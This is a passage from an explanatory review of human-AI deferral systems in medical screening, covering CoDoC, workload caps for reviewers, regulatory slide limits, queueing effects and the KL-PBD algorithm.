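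For example, suppose 100 past patients had scores just above the operating point and 20 of them had cancer. The AI flags all 100, so it catches all 20 cancers but raises 80 false alarms. If clinicians caught 17 of the cancers and raised 20 false alarms, deferring at this score means 3 more missed cancers and 60 fewer false alarms. The developer chooses in advance how to weight sensitivity against specificity, and CoDoC defers if the trade is worthwhile under that weighting.

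Cancers are rare, so many different thresholds may fit a small set of past cases equally well. CoDoC therefore uses smoothing, which lets each past case count towards nearby scores too. Compared with a direct search for the best thresholds, smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 past cases but made almost no difference with large datasets.

The main test used past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. The sensitivities below look low partly because they are measured against every cancer found in that time.

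| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it did slightly better than double reading alone on both measures and used a third as many human readings. If each deferred case took the usual 2.1 readings, CoDoC deferred about a third of the mammograms.

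The result for one reader is less convincing. Compared with double reading, specificity was higher but sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means missing about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this result as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of a single reader's workload. Their statistical test treated a sensitivity loss of less than 5 points as acceptable, but a screening programme might well find such a loss unacceptable.

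In a test at a New York hospital with a different AI, CoDoC raised specificity from 84.5% for a single reader to 90.9%, with the same sensitivity and 53% fewer readings. That test included only about 30 cancers, so it provides little evidence about sensitivity. In a US population described as new to the AI, CoDoC raised specificity by 3.2 percentage points with 55% fewer readings.

CoDoC was less consistently useful for tuberculosis. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, to decide who needed a laboratory test. For three systems, specificity rose by 1.7 to 5.0 points compared with the AI alone, with a radiologist reading 26% to 34% of the X-rays. Deferral did not help the two most accurate systems. Even when the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate ranges of scores and train on the test cases, it gained almost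 nothing. A hospital using either of those systems would gain little from this kind of deferral, however high the cap.

CoDoC relies on one score, so it must treat a murky X-ray and an unfamiliar one alike if they get the same score. The deferral rate also depends on who comes for screening. CoDoC deferred more mammograms from women over 70, although age was not one of its inputs, so a programme that invited more older women would probably give its clinicians more to read.

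These simulations used old records. The researchers chose settings for accuracy and then counted the readings, rather than starting from a cap. CoDoC can include a penalty on deferrals, but the results above do not show how accurate it would be if the English centres could manage only 0.3 readings per case.

### Several reviewers with separate limits

A department usually has more than one reviewer. If one radiologist is the best at every type of case, a system that always picks the best reader will send that person every deferred case. Each reviewer therefore needs a separate limit.

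*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* presents a system called DeCCaF that applies these limits to a batch of cases, such as a day's work. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right about each case. A second model estimates this for each reviewer, using the case's features and the reviewer's identity. Because the second model covers the whole team, data on one reviewer's mistakes can improve its predictions for colleagues with few past cases. A solver then looks for the assignment that keeps everyone within their limit and has the highest expected number of correct decisions.

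Considering the whole batch matters because the best reviewer for one case may be more useful elsewhere. Suppose Dr A and Dr B each have time for one more X-ray:

| | Dr A is right | Dr B is right |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray 1 | 95% | 94% |
| X-ray 2 | 90% | 60% |

A system that takes the X-rays in order gives the first to Dr A and the second to Dr B, for an expected 1.55 correct answers. Swapping the two assignments raises this to 1.84. The solver can find the swap only if both X-rays are available before either doctor starts. Finding the best assignment for a large batch can take a long time, so the developers set a time limit. On their computer, allowing more than 60 seconds made no significant difference.

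DeCCaF takes the limits as an input each time it runs, so a department can change them when someone is on holiday. The number of deferred cases can't exceed the limit, whatever the patient mix. DeCCaF also keeps the AI's training separate from the assignment of cases, because an AI that has learned to neglect the cases reviewers usually take will do badly on them when the reviewers are away.

The evidence for DeCCaF comes from a bank fraud test in which nine simulated analysts reviewed suspicious applications to open an account. Their error rates varied with the details of each application. DeCCaF reduced the average cost of errors by 8.4% and did significantly better than a rival deferral method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth it was no better than assigning cases at random. The analysts reviewed about nine tenths of the cases, so the test provides little evidence of how DeCCaF would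 perform in a hospital that can review only one in ten.

Nguyen and colleagues, at the universities of Surrey and Monash, instead set the limits during training. Their system estimates which decision-maker, human or AI, should take each training case. It then adjusts these estimates as little as possible to keep each decision-maker's average share of cases between a lower and an upper bound, and learns from the adjusted estimates. In effect, the adjustment adds a penalty for each overused reviewer, much like the penalty λ on reviews in the previous section.

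Nguyen and colleagues tested this on images of colon tissue, using the recorded answers of three pathologists with accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99%. The AI was meant to decide about a quarter of the images itself. Without limits on individual pathologists, the most accurate one received 46% of all images and the system was right 97.4% of the time. When referrals were split equally among the three, that pathologist received 26% and the system's accuracy fell to 96.4%. That is about 40% more errors, though Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss small.

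Whether the equal split is worthwhile depends on how much accuracy the best pathologist would lose by reading so many images. The experiment can't measure that loss because it used recorded answers, which don't get worse with overwork. AlphaGalileo's press release about the research, *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*, reports that no pathologist was overwhelmed, but the pathologists had given their answers beforehand.

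Balancing the work can also improve accuracy by making the system less dependent on one person. On images of mouse bone with eight annotators, the person who did best on the training images was not consistently the best on new ones, and accuracy rose when the system spread the work.

Limits set in training hold only approximately. In a test with two pathologists, the target was for each to receive 25% of the images and for the AI to decide the other half. The pathologists actually received 24.9% and 20.4%, and the AI decided 54.7%. Here the error reduced the human workload, but an error could also increase it.

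*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) describes a way to correct such drift while the system is running. Each decision-maker has a target share of the cases, and the system keeps a running total of how far each one is over it. If a radiologist's target is 10%, each case she receives adds 0.9 to her total and each case that goes elsewhere subtracts 0.1, down to a minimum of zero. Before choosing who gets the next case, the system multiplies her total by a constant and subtracts the result from her estimated accuracy. If she has had too many cases lately, she gets another only when her advantage in estimated accuracy is unusually large.

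Wu and colleagues call this count a virtual queue, although it does not track waiting patients. They proved that it can't grow beyond a fixed size, so over thousands of cases the radiologist's share cannot stay far above 10%. If the patient mix changes in a way that would push a fixed threshold over the cap, their method exceeds the cap only temporarily. But 10% of cases on a busy day may be more than she can read.

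The method also learns each decision-maker's strengths as it assigns cases. In the experiments, it consistently made fewer errors than random assignment that gave each decision-maker the same share of cases. Assigning cases in batches of 100 worked slightly better than assigning them one at a time, but added some delay. Most of the decision-makers were computer models, including two medical image classifiers trained at different hospitals. One test used real people's answers, but the task was to label noisy pictures of everyday objects.

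### How much human data each method needs

These methods differ a good deal in what they need to know about reviewers, and in whether anyone has tested them with real ones.

| Method | Human data needed | Reviewers in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | One human answer for each training case | Real radiologists for the chest X-rays; simulated in some other tests |
| CoDoC | The usual clinical decision for each past case | Real clinicians' past decisions |
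| DeCCaF | One reviewer's answer per case, with the reviewer's identity | Nine simulated fraud analysts |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Answers from some of the reviewers on each case | Real annotators for medical images; simulated for everyday images |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from several reviewers on each case | Real annotators on three datasets; simulated on three |
| Wu and colleagues | The chosen decision-maker's result on each new case | Mostly computer models; real people in one test |

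A hospital that uses single reading will usually have one answer per patient in its records, which is enough for CoDoC or DeCCaF. Earlier methods for several reviewers often required each reviewer to label every training case. Nguyen and colleagues' system instead estimates what a reviewer would have said when an answer is missing, and they tested it with up to 70% of each reviewer's answers removed. On colon images with two pathologists, its average accuracy across levels of coverage was 88.4% with 70% of the answers missing, compared with 90.5% with 30% missing.

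In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) reduce the work experts do during training by choosing which answers to collect from them. They matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the usual requests to experts. The budget in the title limits this training work, not the number of cases that reviewers receive afterwards.

The true diagnosis can be harder to get than the reviewers' answers. Zhang and colleagues train on a consensus label estimated from the answers of several annotators and the AI. This helps when there is no biopsy, but the label can repeat mistakes that the annotators share. Wu and colleagues assume that the system receives the correct answer immediately after each decision. But in breast screening, a missed cancer may take years to appear, so a system that keeps training while in use could send many women's mammograms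 to the wrong reader before the results showed a problem.

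## How the size of the cap is chosen

Someone has to choose the cap before a hospital can train a system to stay under it. They can base it on the time reviewers have, the costs of reviews and errors, the number of missed cancers that is acceptable, or a regulator's rule. These approaches can conflict, because keeping missed cancers within the acceptable number may require passing on more cases than reviewers have time for.

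### From the time available

The simplest calculation divides the time reviewers have by the time they would need to read everything:

β = usable reviewer minutes ÷ (cases × minutes per deferred case)

Suppose an AI handles 600 X-rays a day, and a radiologist has 3 hours a day to read the ones it defers. If interruptions take up 20% of that time, 144 minutes remain. At 4 minutes a case, the radiologist can read 36 cases, so the cap is 6%. At 6 minutes a case, the radiologist can read only 24, so the cap is 4%.

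The time per case should be measured on deferred cases, because ordinary ones may be quicker to read. If the hospital assumes 4 minutes and deferred cases take 6, a 6% cap gives the radiologist 216 minutes of work but only 144 minutes to do it. If two people must read each deferred case, the cap halves.

### When other work competes for the same time

It is sometimes better to leave some of the available time unfilled. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied alerts that prompt someone to request or provide care. Flagged patients compete for appointments with people who request care without an alert.

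In the example, 100 people share 20 appointments. Each person has a 10% chance of requesting one, which rises to 60% if the AI flags them. Their probabilities of needing care are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the AI ranks people perfectly by this probability. If more than 20 people request appointments, those seen are chosen at random. The last column follows from these assumptions.

| Share flagged | Requests | People seen who need care |
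|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 9.8 |
| 20% | 20 | 14.0 |
| 30% | 25 | 14.2 |
| 40% | 30 | 14.0 |

Flagging 20% of patients matches requests to appointments, but flagging 30% does slightly better because flagged patients then get more of the appointments. The difference is trivial here, but it grows when appointments are scarce. With only 10 appointments, requests from unflagged patients fill them all, so matching requests to appointments means flagging nobody, and 5 of the 10 people seen need care. Flagging 30% raises that to 7.1.

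Chan and colleagues proved that setting the cap to match capacity is best when nobody requests care without an alert, or when there is enough capacity. The first condition holds for a radiologist whose reserved hours go only to deferred cases, but not for one who also takes calls from the wards during those hours. Even when reviewers take such calls, a hospital should set the cap above capacity only if the deferred cases that nobody reads are handled safely. If reviewers can see the scores and take the highest first, low-value requests no longer crowd out the others.

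The researchers also ran a simulation with records from eight New York hospitals. An AI flagged patients at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and a physician assistant covering 200 patients had time to check between 10 and 100 of them per shift. Using thresholds that ignored this capacity led to up to 40% fewer sepsis cases being found in time than using the best threshold. Setting the threshold to match capacity worked well except when capacity was low. The researchers based the chances that a patient would be checked with and without an alert on discussions with a clinician, so the 40% is only a rough guide to the effect in a real hospital.

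Capacity also affected which model was better. One model had an AUC of 0.826 and the other 0.806. AUC measures how well a model's scores rank sick patients above healthy ones across all possible thresholds. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30 patients, the model with the lower AUC found up to 22.8% more cases. A hospital with a tight cap should therefore compare models at the thresholds it would use.

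### From costs

A hospital that can buy more reading time should raise the cap until one more review would cost more than the errors it prevents. If a review costs c and an average error costs L, a case is worth deferring when review is expected to reduce errors by more than c/L.

In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, a review prevented 0.15 errors on average for the unfamiliar images, 0.06 for the subtle ones and 0.02 for the murky ones. Suppose a review costs £15:

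| Cost of an error | Errors a review must prevent | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 0.075 | 10% |
| £500 | 0.03 | 30% |
| £1,000 | 0.015 | 40% |

These prices are invented, but they show how much depends on a figure people may never agree on. The cost of a review is also uncertain, because four minutes of a radiologist's salary is an underestimate if the review delays another patient's CT report.

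A hospital can also use the calculation to decide whether to hire more radiologists. If an error costs £500 and radiologists have time to review only 10% of the X-rays, the next review would prevent £30 of errors and cost £15. Paying for more reviews is worthwhile until the cap reaches 30%. If an error costs only £200 and radiologists have time to review 20%, half of that time would be better spent on other work.

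*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making in screening mammography* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) compares the costs of having radiologists read every mammogram, having AI read every one, and having AI read first and refer some to radiologists. According to the Illinois News Bureau, sharing the work saved up to 30%. That figure is the best case from a model, and a programme with different wages, follow-up costs or legal risks could get a different result.

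### From tolerated misses

Many screening programmes would rather not put a figure on the harm of a missed cancer. They can instead decide what share of cancers the AI may wrongly clear, and set the threshold to stay within that limit.

An early study of this approach, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019), used 2,652 mammograms, 653 of them with cancer, that radiologists had already read for other studies. An AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, on a scale calibrated so that about a tenth of normal mammograms got each score. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had cleared every mammogram scored at or below a chosen threshold and radiologists had read the rest.

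Clearing cases with scores of 1 or 2 cut reading by 17% and excluded 1% of the cancers. Clearing cases with scores up to 5 cut reading by 47% and excluded 7% of the cancers. Human reviewers would still read 83% of cases under the first threshold and 53% under the second, far more than the 6% deferred in the X-ray example.

Ordinary screening involves far fewer cancers, so the savings in readings would be slightly larger, at about 20% and 50%. If a programme screens 10,000 women and would normally find 60 cancers, the lower threshold clears about 2,000 women and misses 0.6 cancers, or one for every 3,300 unread mammograms. The higher threshold clears another 3,000 women and misses another 3.6 cancers, or one for every 830 additional unread mammograms, which is four times the rate at the lower threshold.

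The 1% figure is based on only nine cancers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.6%. To be reasonably sure that an AI wrongly clears fewer than 1% of cancers, a programme would need to test it on about 300 cancers and find no such errors. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that means screening about 50,000 women.

A radiologist might also have missed a cancer that the AI clears. The researchers show one low-scoring cancer that all six radiologists missed. Some of the cancers in the study were found by other means, such as ultrasound, so the 1% may be an overestimate of the harm in screening. The higher threshold also removed 27% of the mammograms with benign lesions, some of which would have led to false alarms.

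The radiologists' average AUC barely changed at either threshold, but AUC can stay the same even if more cancers are missed, as long as false alarms also fall. The analysis also assumed that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they had before. Some of the researchers were affiliated with ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI.

A limit on misses may require more reading than a department can provide. If a programme will accept missing only 1% of cancers, this AI has to pass on about 80% of mammograms. If readers have time for only 60%, no cap meets both conditions. The programme then needs to add readers, get a better AI or accept more misses.

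### From rules

Laws sometimes limit how much one person may read. US federal regulations (eCFR), for example, limit the work of cytotechnologists, who examine slides of cells, including cervical smears, for signs of cancer. Each may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours. Someone who spends four hours on slides may examine at most 50.

The regulations forbid laboratories to treat 100 as a target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each cytotechnologist, based partly on a second look at 10% of the slides that person called negative, and reassess it at least every six months. A hospital could similarly set radiologists' capacity for deferred cases based on their accuracy as well as their speed.

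*Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by a US Food and Drug Administration official, says the limit of 100 slides came from expert consensus. That allows 4.8 minutes per slide over eight hours. PathologyOutlines, a reference website for pathologists, lists lower daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the UK, although countries may count slides differently.

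Counting slides is more complicated when a device picks out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells. The cytotechnologist looks at those parts first and examines the whole slide if anything seems wrong. The FDA tells laboratories to count a slide as half if the cytotechnologist views only the selected parts, one if they go straight to a full examination, and one and a half if they do both.

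If a share q of the machine-screened slides needs a full examination after the first look, the average slide counts as

0.5 × (1 − q) + 1.5 × q = 0.5 + q

and the daily maximum is 100 ÷ (0.5 + q). When a fifth of slides need the full examination, one person can handle 142 in a day. When half do, the maximum is 100, the same as without the machine. A device that sends too many slides for full examination therefore adds nothing to a laboratory's legal capacity.

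This counting rule replaced a looser one. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the first such device, approved in 2003, had a limit of 200 slides a day, and a rival had a limit of 170. If a fifth of those 200 slides needed a full examination, they would count as 140 under the newer method. Even 100 may be too many, since recommendations that CAP Today reported in 2015 advised laboratories to average no more than 70 a day, counted by the FDA's method.

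Gutierrez proposed replacing the fixed weights with weights that are based on each person's recent working speed and kept within a range. That would suit people who are naturally fast or slow, but it could reward rushing unless supervisors also checked accuracy.

New York State has been stricter than the federal government, with a limit of 80 gynaecological slides a day, or up to 96 for experienced people with special approval. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (August 2026) proposed raising the limit to 100 and dropping the special approvals. The state counts only the hours a person spends examining slides, excluding breaks and other duties. The capacity formula should count usable minutes the same way.

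Regulators can also limit the share of cases that a machine decides alone. In the late 1990s, an FDA advisory panel voted 8–0 to recommend approval of AutoPap, a device that could mark some cervical smears as needing no human examination (The Gray Sheet, *NeoPath AutoPap Automated Pap Smear Analyzer Recommended for Primary Screening*). The approved device could exempt up to a quarter of slides, so people had to examine at least three quarters, even if a laboratory was short of staff.

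Hologic's Genius system, a newer AI system for cervical slides, shows the reviewer a gallery of suspicious cells from each slide. The FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* requires the reviewer to look through the whole gallery before reaching a diagnosis. The deferral rate is therefore effectively 100%, so any saving has to come from faster reviews. Hologic's *Genius Digital Diagnostics System* page counts each review as half a slide, and Hologic (2024) tells laboratory supervisors to set individual workload limits.

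European rules are less specific about numbers. The European Commission's breast screening guidelines, which are not legally binding, suggest double reading, with consensus or arbitration when readers disagree. A programme that follows them does not let the AI decide any mammogram alone.

Article 14 of the EU's binding AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, including many medical devices, and can disregard or override their output. The article sets no minimum share of cases for human review, so a hospital can't derive a cap from it. This duty was originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

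### Testing whether to move the cap

Once a system is running, a hospital can check whether the cap is too low or too high by comparing cases on either side of the deferral threshold, as described earlier. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity.

The hospital plots accuracy against the rejector's score. It fits one line to the cases just below the threshold and another to those just above, giving the nearest cases the most weight. The gap between the lines at the threshold, τ, is the reviewers' accuracy minus the AI's on borderline cases.

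The lines matter because accuracy may change gradually with the score. If higher-scoring cases are harder for everyone, comparing averages alone would make reviewers look less accurate than they are.

If τ is positive, raising the cap a little would prevent errors, and it is worth doing if τ exceeds the break-even figure c/L. If a review costs £15 and an error costs £500, the break-even figure is 0.03, so a τ of 0.06 favours a higher cap and a τ of 0.02 favours a lower one. If τ is negative, the AI is better than the reviewers on borderline cases, and the hospital should defer less even if reviews are free. Where misses matter more than false alarms, the hospital can compare the average cost of errors on each side instead of accuracy.

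The average benefit across all deferred cases is a poor guide to choosing the cap. In the X-ray example, the 400 reviews allowed by a 40% cap prevent 29 errors, or 0.07 per review, but one more review would prevent none. Palomba and colleagues found a similar contrast in real chest X-rays. When the AI kept 80% of the images, radiologists were about 21 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the rest. But the researchers could not detect a clear benefit from deferring cases at the threshold, at any of the caps they tried.

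The inconclusive result could mean that there was little benefit left, or that the test was too small to find it. The test had fewer than 900 X-rays, and only those near the threshold provide much information. Most results on the other real datasets were also inconclusive. The method worked on a large artificial dataset, where its results favoured less deferral when the AI kept few cases and more when it kept many.

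By a rough calculation, a hospital needs about 350 cases on each side of the threshold to detect a rise in accuracy from 88% to 94% with 80% probability. If the narrow band on each side contains 5% of all cases, the hospital needs 7,000 cases in total, which takes about 12 days at 600 X-rays a day. Detecting a rise from 92% to 94% requires about 50,000 cases, which takes 12 weeks. Fitting lines requires more data than these simple comparisons, and rare diseases require far more.

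The method assumes that only the decision-maker changes abruptly at the threshold. This assumption would fail if, for example, staff moved worrying cases across the threshold. Palomba and colleagues also warn that experts may put extra effort into cases they know the AI has deferred.

A hospital can't prove that the assumption holds, but it can look for signs that it doesn't. An unusual number of cases just above the threshold suggests that someone is adjusting scores. Patients' ages should not change abruptly at the threshold, since deferral cannot affect them. The hospital can also repeat the analysis at other scores, where the decision-maker stays the same, and should doubt the analysis if it finds large effects there.

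Even a reliable estimate shows only whether to raise or lower the cap, not by how much, so it makes sense to change the cap slightly and measure again. Hospitals that use the same AI with different thresholds can learn more by pooling their records if their reviewers and patients are similar.

The hospital should also check which patients benefit from deferral. In the same chest X-ray data, deferral clearly improved accuracy for men at many of the caps, but the gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. A higher cap chosen on the overall average could therefore use up radiologists' time without helping women much.

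## When cases arrive unevenly and reviewers have a queue

A cap that suits a hospital on average can still fail on a particular day. Suppose 200 X-rays arrive each day and the AI defers each one with a probability of 10%. The daily number of deferrals has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2

Radiologists with time for 24 reviews a day will receive more than 24 on about one day in seven. If they have time for only 20, the average backlog grows to about 50 cases after 250 working days, even though the deferral rate is exactly right. This happens because extra cases from busy days stay in the queue, while unused time on quiet days is lost.

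Real arrivals are less even than this. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied records from a University of Chicago hospital. The gap between examinations during working hours averaged about 2.2 minutes, but was 1.6 minutes on a fairly busy day and 2.7 on a fairly quiet one, so the busy day brought about 70% more examinations per hour than the quiet one. If the daily number of X-rays in the example has a standard deviation of 40, the standard deviation of the deferrals rises from 4.2 to 5.8.

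### How waiting times grow

Suppose a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour, cases arrive at random, and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, if the reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average number of cases waiting or being read is ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing that number by the arrival rate (a step known as Little's law) gives the average time a case spends in the system:

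time in system = 1 ÷ (reading rate − arrival rate)

| Deferred cases per hour | Reviewer busy | Average cases in system | Average time in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 9 | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 19 | 2 hours |

If 80 X-rays arrive each hour, a cap of 10% means an average of 30 minutes from deferral to decision, and a cap of 12% means two and a half hours. Dividing the available time by the reading time, as in the previous section, would allow a cap of 12.5%. That is 10 cases an hour, which leaves no slack, so the average wait keeps growing.

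Most of the harm from an extra deferral falls on other patients. When cases arrive at 8 an hour, each additional deferral adds about 2.5 hours to the combined time that all cases spend in the system, but at 9.5 an hour it adds about 40 hours. A fixed penalty per review therefore cannot be right for both arrival rates.

### Percentages, quotas and budgets

A fixed percentage sends reviewers more cases on busy days. A daily quota avoids this but can waste reviews. In the earlier example, 10% of X-rays are unfamiliar to the AI (a review avoids 0.15 errors on average) and 20% are subtle (0.06 errors). Suppose a day with 300 X-rays is followed by a day with 100. With a quota of 20 reviews a day, radiologists review only 20 of the 30 unfamiliar X-rays on the busy day, and half of the quiet day's reviews go to subtle ones. These 40 reviews avoid 5.1 errors in total. Deferring 10% of X-rays each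 day takes the same number of reviews but covers every unfamiliar X-ray and avoids 6 errors. If the radiologists can read only 20 a day, a queue can still achieve this, provided 10 patients can safely wait until the second day.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that ranking cases by benefit minimizes loss for a fixed number of reviews. Ranking is also difficult under a daily quota, because a hospital can't pick the top 20 cases of the day until the day is over. If it defers cases as they arrive, using a threshold meant to select 20 cases out of 200, a 300-case day uses up the quota about two thirds of the way through, and the AI decides every later case, however difficult.

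A total budget limits deferrals over a longer period. In *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024), the system estimates how well the human and the AI would each do on a case, then subtracts a penalty for using the human. The penalty rises when the system uses the budget faster than the average pace allowed and falls when it uses the budget more slowly. The system stops deferring cases once the budget is almost gone.

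In tests on 50,000 artificial cases, this method came close to the best fixed policy, which was given everyone's abilities from the start. When the human's strengths were unrelated to the AI's, it also beat the best rule based only on the AI's expected performance. The two did about equally well when the human did best exactly where the AI did worst, because the AI's weakness was then enough to identify the cases worth deferring.

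Reid and colleagues' budget does not account for waiting, though. A hospital with 5,000 reviews for the year could stay within its budget while sending its radiologists 60 cases in one afternoon. The penalty for sending a case to review depends on how many reviews the system has used, not on how many cases are still waiting, which is what matters to the next patient.

### A threshold that moves with the backlog

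*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, from researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, puts the queue into the decision itself. In each round, a question may arrive. A language model answers it and gives a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or defers the question to an expert. The cost of the round is

c_hold · B + c_exp · A + c_e · (1 − A) · (1 − Y)

B is the number of cases already waiting, and c_hold is the cost of keeping one of them waiting for a round. A is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it accepts the AI's answer. Y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The review cost, c_exp, applies when the system defers, and the error cost, c_e, applies only when it accepts a wrong answer.

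The best policy defers a question if the AI's expected error cost exceeds the marginal cost of deferral. If h is the probability that the AI is right at the given confidence level, the rule is to defer when

c_e · (1 − h) > M(B)

The marginal cost, M(B), is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all future costs from making the queue one case longer. It rises with the backlog, so the longer the queue, the less reliable the AI must be for deferral to be worthwhile.

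The researchers' experiments set the cost of an error at 1, a review at 0.25 and a round of waiting at 0.03. In each round there was a 35% chance that the expert finished a case, and the queue could hold eight. With these values, the thresholds for the last question of a run work out as follows:

| Cases already waiting | Defer if the AI's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69% |
| 2 | 52% |
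| 4 | 35% |
| 7 | 9% |
| 8 | Deferral impossible |

Deferring a question earlier in the run can also delay later questions, which can lower these thresholds further. In the researchers' calculations, the thresholds were higher when experts worked faster.

The system has to learn h from the experts' answers. This is difficult because experts check the AI's answer only on cases the system defers. The label then arrives only when an expert reaches the case, so a longer queue also slows learning.

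Suppose the first three deferred answers at some confidence level all turn out to be right. A system that relies on this record will estimate the AI's accuracy at that level as 100% and stop deferring those cases. It will then receive no more labels at that level, so the estimate will stay at 100% even if the true accuracy is 60%.

The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, avoids this by being pessimistic. For each confidence level, it uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews so far, and then applies the rule above as if that figure were true. After N reviews in which a fraction ĥ of the AI's answers were right, the figure is the smallest q for which

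N · kl(ĥ, q) ≤ log T + log log T

T is the number of rounds in the run. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, kl, measures how poorly an accuracy of q would explain the observed record. The rest of the name stands for "pessimistic Bellman deferral". In a run of 100,000 rounds, three right answers out of three give a figure of only 1%, so the system keeps deferring while there is room. Ten out of ten give 25%. After 39 right answers in a row, the figure passes 69%, which is high enough for the system to accept the AI's answers even if the expert is idle.

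The theoretical guarantees limit regret, the extra loss compared with a policy that faces the same queue but knows the AI's accuracy from the start. With K confidence levels, regret grows no faster than about √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. A run 100 times as long therefore has about 10 times the regret, and the regret per question falls to about a tenth. If the AI's accuracy is never very close to a threshold, regret grows only with the logarithm of T. The researchers also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

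They tested the method on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, using two small language models from the Qwen family. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence score was the share of answers that agreed. The score was almost useless for predicting accuracy, which barely varied among scores below 100%. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

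A system that took these scores at face value had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+, a less cautious version of KL-PBD. On two sets of mathematics questions, where the scores were more informative, this system did about as well as the original KL-PBD. Accounting for the queue generally helped a lot when experts were slow, but made no difference when they could answer every question before the next one arrived.

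No clinician took part in the MedMCQA test. The answer key served as the expert, in line with the model's assumption that experts "always provide the correct answer". This is a serious gap for a hospital. The KTH rule would value a review of the murky X-rays in the earlier example at 30 percentage points when it is worth 2, and would fill the queue with them. Using the benefit of deferral in place of the AI's error rate would fix the rule, but the labels would still contain the radiologist's mistakes. The model also assumes that every case takes the same time to review on average, although difficult ones may well take longer.

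Another objection to any moving threshold is that two patients with identical X-rays may get different decision-makers because one arrived at nine in the morning and the other during the afternoon rush. That may still be better than making everyone wait, but the hospital should check how often the AI's errors occur at busy times.

### Deciding now and reviewing later

In the KTH model, a deferred question has no answer until the expert reaches it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a different arrangement, in which an AI immediately keeps or removes each social media post and a human reviewer may correct the decision later. A post waiting for review already has a provisional decision, so delay matters most when that decision is wrong.

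Lykouris and Weng's system admits a post to the review queue if the expected loss from relying on the AI exceeds the estimated loss from lengthening the queue. It estimates the loss from lengthening the queue from the number of similar posts already waiting. A fixed threshold admits too many posts when arrivals surge and too few when reviewers have time to spare. Lykouris and Weng proved that their rule comes close to the best use of reviewers' time even when arrivals and staffing vary, and it did better in simulations than rules that ignored the queue.

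To deal with the missing labels, their learning version also admits some posts to the queue mainly because a human label would improve later decisions, and it moves these to the front. Only one such post can be waiting at a time, so learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. A hospital could similarly reserve a few reviews for cases that the AI would otherwise decide alone.

Provisional decisions suit some clinical work better than others. An emergency department can call a patient back the next morning if a radiologist finds a fracture that the AI missed. A provisional "no stroke" is much more dangerous, because it may be too late for treatment by the time a radiologist looks.

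### Moving urgent scans to the front

For urgent scans, hospitals have mostly used AI to reorder the worklist, not to decide cases. The FDA has cleared more than 87 devices that flag suspicious scans for earlier reading. FDA researchers have used queueing theory to estimate how much time these devices save.

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, modelled one radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time. A tenth of patients have the disease. The AI flags 95% of them, along with 12% of everyone else, and the radiologist interrupts other work to read flagged scans. The average wait for patients with the disease falls by about 36 minutes.

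Nobody reads any faster, so other patients must wait longer. The same assumptions give these average waits before reading begins:

| Scans | Share of all scans | Wait without AI | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20% | 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Not flagged | 80% | 40 minutes | 50 minutes |
| All | 100% | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |

Ten extra minutes of waiting matters little for healthy patients, but the unflagged group also includes the 5% of diseased patients whom the AI misses and patients with other urgent conditions that it is not designed to detect. The benefit of reordering also depends on how busy the department is. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the average wait without AI is about 4 minutes, so reordering can save very little time.

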